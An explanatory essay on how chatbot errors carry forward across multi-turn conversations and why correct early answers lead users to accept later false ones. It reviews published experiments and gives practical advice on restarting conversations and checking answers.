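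In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models, revealing an instruction gradually lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving it in full at the start. At that rate, a score of 90 would fall to about 55. When the models received the same pieces all at once in a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. In the task closest to web search, summarizing about twenty documents with citations, GPT-4.1's score fell from 26.5 to 13.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 31.2 to 24.9.

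The models kept most of their ability. In the best tenth of attempts at each task, performance fell by only 16% on average. But the gap between the best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on those answers. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions.

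Spreading an instruction over just two turns was enough to cause the problem. But translation hardly suffered when the sentences arrived in batches, because the model could handle each batch by itself. A series of separate questions in one conversation should therefore be less risky than a single question that the user keeps refining.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that a rerun by Laban's team found a 33% drop, six points smaller than the earlier one. Some models lost only 10% to 20% in programming. The real improvement may be smaller, since the new baseline seems to be the instruction's pieces given as a list, while the old baseline was the original instruction.

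Users also change their minds, which the original experiment left out. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this with conversations of up to seven turns in which the user twice added a detail, twice changed one, and twice moved on to a related task. The final request was always the same as in a single-message version, so the two scores are directly comparable.

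| Model | Arithmetic, one message | Arithmetic, conversation | Finding facts by search, one message | Finding facts by search, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% | 51% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% | 79.5% | 55% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% | 78.5% | 36% | 15% |

The arithmetic is at primary school level, yet GPT-5.5 went from making almost no mistakes to getting about one in five answers wrong. The search test had only 100 questions, so Kimi's three-point drop could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's drop could not be explained that way.

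Researchers disagree about why this happens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misinterpret what the user wants but can still do the task. When they added a program that rewrote the user's vague messages as explicit instructions, the models regained much of the lost performance. Chen's team attributes the problem to the models' reliance on their earlier replies. Both causes can be present at once. When Huang and colleagues removed the earlier replies from conversations like Laban's but kept the user's messages, accuracy only partly recovered.

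### Forgetting what the user said

A chatbot can fail without making a false statement if it stops taking an early message into account. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions in passing that a cat sheds hair on the couch. More than 40 turns later, after talk of skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten easy flowers for the home. If the chatbot doesn't take the cat into account, it may give a list that looks helpful but includes lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

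The best of the 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and a reply could have to satisfy as many as 176 conditions, so the score doesn't mean that a chatbot forgets something in most long conversations. They also reviewed real chats from a pool likely to contain problems. Of 1,354 chats with a substantive fault, just under half had one of the six kinds that the test covers, such as a forgotten condition or an outdated value. Most of the others involved invented facts, technical failures or a lack of subject knowledge.

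It takes one sentence to repeat an important condition in the message where it matters. The cat's owner could ask for flowers that are safe for cats.

### What the tests measure, and for how long

Most of these experiments measure whether a model completes a task, and few measure whether statements about the world are true. Most of the conversations are also short.

| Test | Turns | What it measures |
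|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 3 | Whether sources support the claims and, in programming, whether packages and functions exist |
| Huang and colleagues | About 5 on average | Whether earlier replies distort later ones, including through false facts |
| Tack and colleagues | Up to 7 | Whether the model completes the final task, which in one of four tests is finding a fact |
| *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* | 8 | Whether code that worked keeps working |
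| Ye and colleagues | 12–76 | Whether the reply respects what the user said earlier |

The evidence on false facts comes from the shortest conversations. None of these tests measured how likely a wrong date in the first turn is to still cause errors in the thirtieth. The arithmetic results plausibly apply to facts too, because the model reads its earlier replies the same way in both cases, but the percentages may differ.

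### Finding the earliest wrong turn

When a reply looks wrong, the error may have started much earlier in the conversation. The user can trace the doubtful claim back to where it first appeared and check what it was based on. In the grant conversation, the survey date of 31 March was based on the closing date in the first reply. That closing date wasn't based on anything else in the conversation, so the user can check it against the official page.

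Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, published in October, describe a program called Loci that automates a search of this kind. It deals with misread wishes instead of false facts. Suppose that a user has asked for a flight and the chatbot has recorded three conditions: it must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost under £200. Only one flight meets all three, and the user rejects it, so at least one condition must be wrong. Three other flights fail only the time condition, one fails only the price condition, and none fails only the condition that it be direct. If exactly one condition is wrong and all the flights are equally likely, then

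chance that the time condition is wrong = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

Loci extends this reasoning to conversations with several errors. Depending on its confidence, it deletes the suspected condition, asks the user to confirm it, or leaves everything in place. In a guessing game with deliberately inserted errors, the condition it suspected first was a real error 74% of the time at the highest error rate, compared with 63% for the simple counting used in the flight example.

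The model that had made the errors was worse at finding them. In free conversation, recovery was slower when Llama 3.1 8B picked out its own mistakes, and Loci reduced the number of extra exchanges by 41% on average. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, but the result is one more reason not to rely on a chatbot to find its own mistakes. A user can apply the idea behind the program without the mathematics by first checking the early statement that rules out the most otherwise plausible answers.

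### Correcting or restarting

A correction in the same conversation should name the false statement, give the right one and list what needs to change as a result. "The closing date is 14 March, not 14 April. Please redo the survey date" is less likely to leave the old date in use than "Isn't it March?" The false replies still remain in the context, however. The small models in Chen's experiment got between 19% and 41% of the arithmetic problems wrong even after the user had corrected every figure.

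Laban and Hayashi's results allow a direct comparison of correcting and restarting. These are the average scores on four of their tasks:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with all earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated once at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Everything together in a fresh conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |

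Repeating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost, while giving it the same information in a fresh conversation recovered nearly all of it. Both methods gave the model the same information, so the difference must come from the earlier conversation. However, these are old models, and the tasks were not about facts.

Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has told it and taking the result to a new conversation. For factual questions, the user first has to check that summary outside the chat and keep only the facts that are confirmed. In the grant example, the wrong date of 30 April appears in the user's fifth message, so a faithful summary would carry it into the new conversation.

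Morosini's results favour keeping what is known to be right over restarting with nothing. In the free conversations, a restart that kept only the fact that the last guess was wrong took an average of 42 further exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 8 for Loci's selective repair. The chatbot had to gather all the other information again and could go wrong again on the way. The gap was smaller when the chatbot helped users to find hotels and similar services, where it could recover a lost detail with one simple question. A blank restart took 3.2 exchanges in that setting, and Loci took 2.6. Morosini and colleagues assumed that the user wants one fixed thing from a known list, which doesn't describe most questions about the world.

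Many follow-up questions can be asked in a fresh conversation with little loss. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36% of later messages in real chats make sense without the earlier conversation. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as or better than those from the full history, but deleting the whole history made answers much worse. A user who starts a new conversation should therefore summarize the background in a few sentences.

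### Asking important questions again

Before acting on an answer, it is worth asking the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning the earlier answer, because Zhang found that models could often recognise their mistakes when the original answer was no longer in the conversation. As with two different chatbots, any disagreement shows the user what to look up, but agreement proves little because the chatbot can repeat the same error or rely on the same outdated page both times.

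The new conversation may not be entirely fresh, because some chatbots draw on what they have stored about the user. It is better to make the second attempt in a temporary mode or with this memory switched off, if the chatbot allows either.

For the heating grant, the user can open a new conversation with three facts: the house is a listed building, applications close on 14 March, and the survey must take place at least two weeks before the application. The first comes from the user and the other two from the official page. The user leaves out the 14 April deadline, the extension and the 30 April plan. If the user then asks for a checklist, the chatbot can work out that the survey has to happen by the end of February, a month earlier than it had advised.

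## Why correct early answers lead people to accept later false ones

Errors carry forward in a conversation, and so does the user's opinion of the chatbot. Suppose an opera lover asks a chatbot eight questions about Verdi and Mozart and recognises every answer as correct. The user then asks when a forgotten composer's second opera premiered. The chatbot gives a wrong date, and the user copies it into a programme note without checking it. This is overreliance, because the user could have looked up the date.

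The argument that the eight correct answers contributed to the mistake has four premises:

1. The user can judge some answers, such as those about Verdi.
2. The user infers from these how reliable the chatbot is.
3. The user applies that estimate to answers they can't judge.
4. The more reliable the chatbot seems, the less the user checks.

The first is true of almost anyone who asks about a subject they partly know. The other three are claims about behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven.

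### When the inference is reasonable

Suppose the user starts with no idea how accurate the chatbot is and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The expected accuracy is then 50%, and it changes with each answer the user can judge:

expected accuracy = (correct answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

Eight correct answers out of eight raise the estimate of the chatbot's accuracy to 9/10, or 90%. If one of the eight had been wrong, the estimate would be 80%. It is still rough, since there is a 5% chance that the true accuracy is below 72% even with all eight correct.

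Checking less can also be reasonable. If a check takes two minutes and an undetected error wastes half an hour, checking saves time on average as long as the chance of an error is above one in 15. After eight correct answers the expected chance is one in ten, so checking is still worthwhile. After 13, a check takes as much time as it saves on average, and after 14 it takes more.

All of this assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. Suppose the chatbot is right about famous operas 98% of the time and about obscure ones 50% of the time. About 85% of users who ask it eight questions about famous operas will get only correct answers (0.98⁸), but those answers are little evidence of how accurate it is on obscure operas. If a user thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot is equally accurate on both, and otherwise has no idea how it does on obscure ones, the expected accuracy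 of a ninth answer, about an obscure opera, is halfway between 90% and 50%, or 70%. Even a thousand correct answers about famous operas could not raise that above 75%, because they would not show whether the chatbot is equally accurate on both.

The user may also undercount the chatbot's errors. If 20% of the answers are wrong but the user notices only one error in four, the chatbot will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. People who know less about a subject will notice fewer errors, so the chatbot will seem more accurate to them.

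### Four correct answers, then a false one

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the opera example. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, usually for about a minute each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

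In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in the second they did not. The fifth question in both was one they were unsure about. In the third experiment, the researchers decided at random who got this feedback. The fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the chatbot was always arguing for something false. These are the shares of students who adopted its answer to the fifth question:

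| Chatbot's first four answers | Feedback | Student was unsure | Student was sure and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 95% | 67% |
| Half right | Yes | 80% | Not tested |
| All wrong | Yes | 61% | 21% |
| All right | No | 90% | 38% |
| Half right | No | 88% | Not tested |
| All wrong | No | 89% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference when people received feedback, but no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could be due to chance. The second premise therefore holds only when people find out whether the answers were right.

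Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust up over time. In the first two experiments, a chatbot with no confirmed record persuaded about as many students as one with four confirmed successes. If so, correct early answers mostly preserve existing trust.

The third experiment suggests that correct early answers can also increase acceptance of a later false one. After four correct answers, 38% of students without feedback accepted a false one, compared with 67% of those with feedback. Acceptance in the earlier experiments was already around 90%, which left little room for an increase. The comparison wasn't planned, though, and the feedback also told students that two answers they had been sure of were wrong, so they may have lost confidence in themselves as well as gained confidence in the chatbot. Still, this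 is the most direct evidence that confirmed correct answers make a later false one easier to accept.

In a fourth experiment, participants followed advice from chatbots more often than advice from humans (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the chatbots more than the humans.

The setting differs from ordinary use because the chatbot was trying to persuade, the students were told not to look anything up, and there were only five conversations. There is little direct evidence from long conversations. In a study of computer security advice, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), trust in a chatbot that gave bad advice did not correlate with task order. None of these experiments followed people through dozens of turns.

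### Accepting wrong answers without any record

People also follow chatbots that have no good record. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

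In the first of three experiments, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71.0% with it when its answer was right, and 31.5% with it when its answer was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. Like the students without feedback, these participants had no reliable way to notice that the chatbot was doing badly.

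Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it is an average over everyone with access to the chatbot, and people consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. In the second experiment, regular users with no time limit solved 20% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 47% without it.

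### What experts notice

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied only the order of a system's errors. They showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name from a simulated image-recognition system. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. All the participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

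The order of correct and wrong names made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. It did affect the people with training. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors appeared, as 21 of 28 described afterwards. Those who saw the errors first, which one person called "too scandalous", mostly remained distrustful even though the later names were all correct.

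A good start therefore did not stop the trained participants from noticing later errors, while the novices could not see the errors in either order. The study used an image classifier and relied on participants' own ratings of their trust, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. But the opera lover is worse off than either group, because someone who can confirm the first eight answers as an expert would has reason to trust the ninth, which they can judge no better than a novice.

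*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an error Claude made in April 2026, when it summarised a research paper and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, had co-written the paper, which studied poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol and had nothing to do with memory. The summary was well written, and the precise figure made it look as if someone had checked it. If the paper had been someone else's, Illingworth could not have spotted the error from the summary alone.

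Illingworth finds that newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that people then stop looking for them. The remaining errors are also harder to see. A typical summary now cites a real source but overstates it, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. These are one person's observations, but a user's own count of errors is least reliable when the errors are hard to see and the user has stopped looking for them.

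Even partial knowledge offers some protection against false answers. In the first conversation of the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, before the chatbot had a track record, students discussed questions they felt very sure about. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On the final questions, where they were unsure, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it was right.

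### Why people sometimes abandon a tool

A well-known paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), seems to contradict this. It reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same kind of mistake.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a milder reaction to a modern AI tool. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. The bids should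 therefore have fallen by about 20 cents, but they fell by only six. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected less success than they had seen.)

Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce the bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This fits the third premise, because it suggests that people judge a tool by its overall record and pay little attention to which tasks it fails. But the experiment was not designed to show that.

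Algorithm aversion and overreliance are compatible if users' reactions depend on whether they notice the error. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read step-by-step reasoning from a model, some of it deliberately flawed. Those who spotted a flaw trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. In the pilot of the computer-security study, participants lost trust when the chatbot gave wrong directions for finding settings in Windows. Users discover that kind of error as soon as they follow the directions, but they get no such signal from a bad security policy.

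Seeing errors doesn't always reduce trust. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the 49% may already have been cautious. Others may have decided the errors didn't matter for their uses of the chatbot, since many said their trust depended on the stakes.

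### Citations as a reason not to check

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a ChatGPT-based system ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations that led to pages about the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

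Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but by their figures the effect was very small. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.12 points.

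Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed nine of Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 Americans. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. When some answers contained a broken, irrelevant or invented link, trust did not fall significantly. But each of these answers had only one bad link, so a participant would have had to click on that one to notice. The result shows that people seldom detect a bad link among good ones, but not that they would trust an answer with only bad links just as much.

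### How often people check

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked whenever a participant moved the mouse over it, which revealed its web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and more than half of them never did it. People probably opened the sources for an even smaller share of answers, because opening a page takes more effort than looking at an address. The data are from March 2024, and habits may have changed since then.

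People who checked more also trusted the answers less. This correlation could mean that doubt leads people to check, that checking creates doubt, or both. People's trust in the following answers did not fall measurably after they checked a random citation. They may not have noticed that the link was irrelevant, since the address alone doesn't always show what a page is about.

The fourth premise is that people check less as their trust grows. Ding and colleagues expected checks to become rarer over the ten questions, but found no clear trend. In Li and Aral's experiment, people spent the most time on the first answer and clicked most on its page. Links made people spend longer on the early answers, but this effect faded with later ones. This suggests that people became less careful, but the clicks include those on the rating questions, and people get faster at any questionnaire with practice.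 Participants with higher trust spent less time on each answer, but only by about a second per point of trust.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the earlier research it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. There is better evidence that trust is harmful when the answer is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to end up with the right answer to a search question if the chatbot's first answer was correct, but less likely to if it was wrong.

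The fourth premise is therefore the weakest part of the argument. But the argument does not need it, because most people rarely check answers even at the start, so correct early answers can reduce their checking only a little.

### What reduces overreliance

The problem also affects people who use chatbots at work. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India accepted more than half of a chatbot's incorrect answers, even in clear-cut cases. One version of the chatbot, which presented itself as the health department, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones by slowing them down, but it slowed them down on correct answers too.

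A general warning doesn't seem to do much. The instructions in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but 61% of those who had just seen the chatbot fail four times still accepted its fifth answer. A disclaimer attached to the advice may work better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people gave significantly less weight to a model's advice on numerical estimates when it came with a disclaimer, or when it implied the answer without stating it. But half of the advice was correct, so people who gave it less weight also lost some of its benefit.

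Marking uncertain passages has a similar drawback. Li and Aral coloured statements green if they had valid references and orange if there was conflicting evidence online. On average, the colours lowered trust by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If each version appeared about equally often, the version with both colours hardly changed trust, although Li and Aral write that both versions reduced it. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so the colours didn't encourage closer reading. The experiment did not measure whether people became better at rejecting false statements.

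People are more likely to notice a contradiction in an answer's reasoning than a missing step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people missed the flaw and still relied heavily on the answer in 14.5% of cases when the reasoning contained a contradiction, compared with 27.5% when it left out a step. This suggests that two conflicting answers from separate conversations would help a user notice a problem, though the study did not test that.

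The largest measured improvement came from combining feedback with a reward. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even with both, participants accepted most of the wrong answers.

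Outside an experiment, users have to get this feedback by looking answers up themselves, and its effect depends on which answers they check. In Jones's third experiment, feedback showing a bad record reduced acceptance of a false answer from 48% to 21%, but feedback showing a good record raised it from 38% to 67%. Confirming more answers about Verdi would only increase the opera lover's misplaced trust. Looking up two answers about obscure operas would be more useful. If the user starts with no idea of the chatbot's accuracy on these, two wrong answers lower the estimate to 25% and two correct ones raise it to 75%, which is as high as any number of questions about Verdi could raise it.

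Another option is to check at fixed intervals, such as every fifth answer, however convincing it seems. Because the user decides this in advance, growing trust is less likely to interfere. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, so checking five of 25 answers would take ten minutes, compared with 50 minutes for all of them. However, five checks can easily miss the errors, and none of these experiments tested such a schedule. A failed check can warn the user that a chatbot is unreliable, but the user would still need to check the date in the programme note separately.
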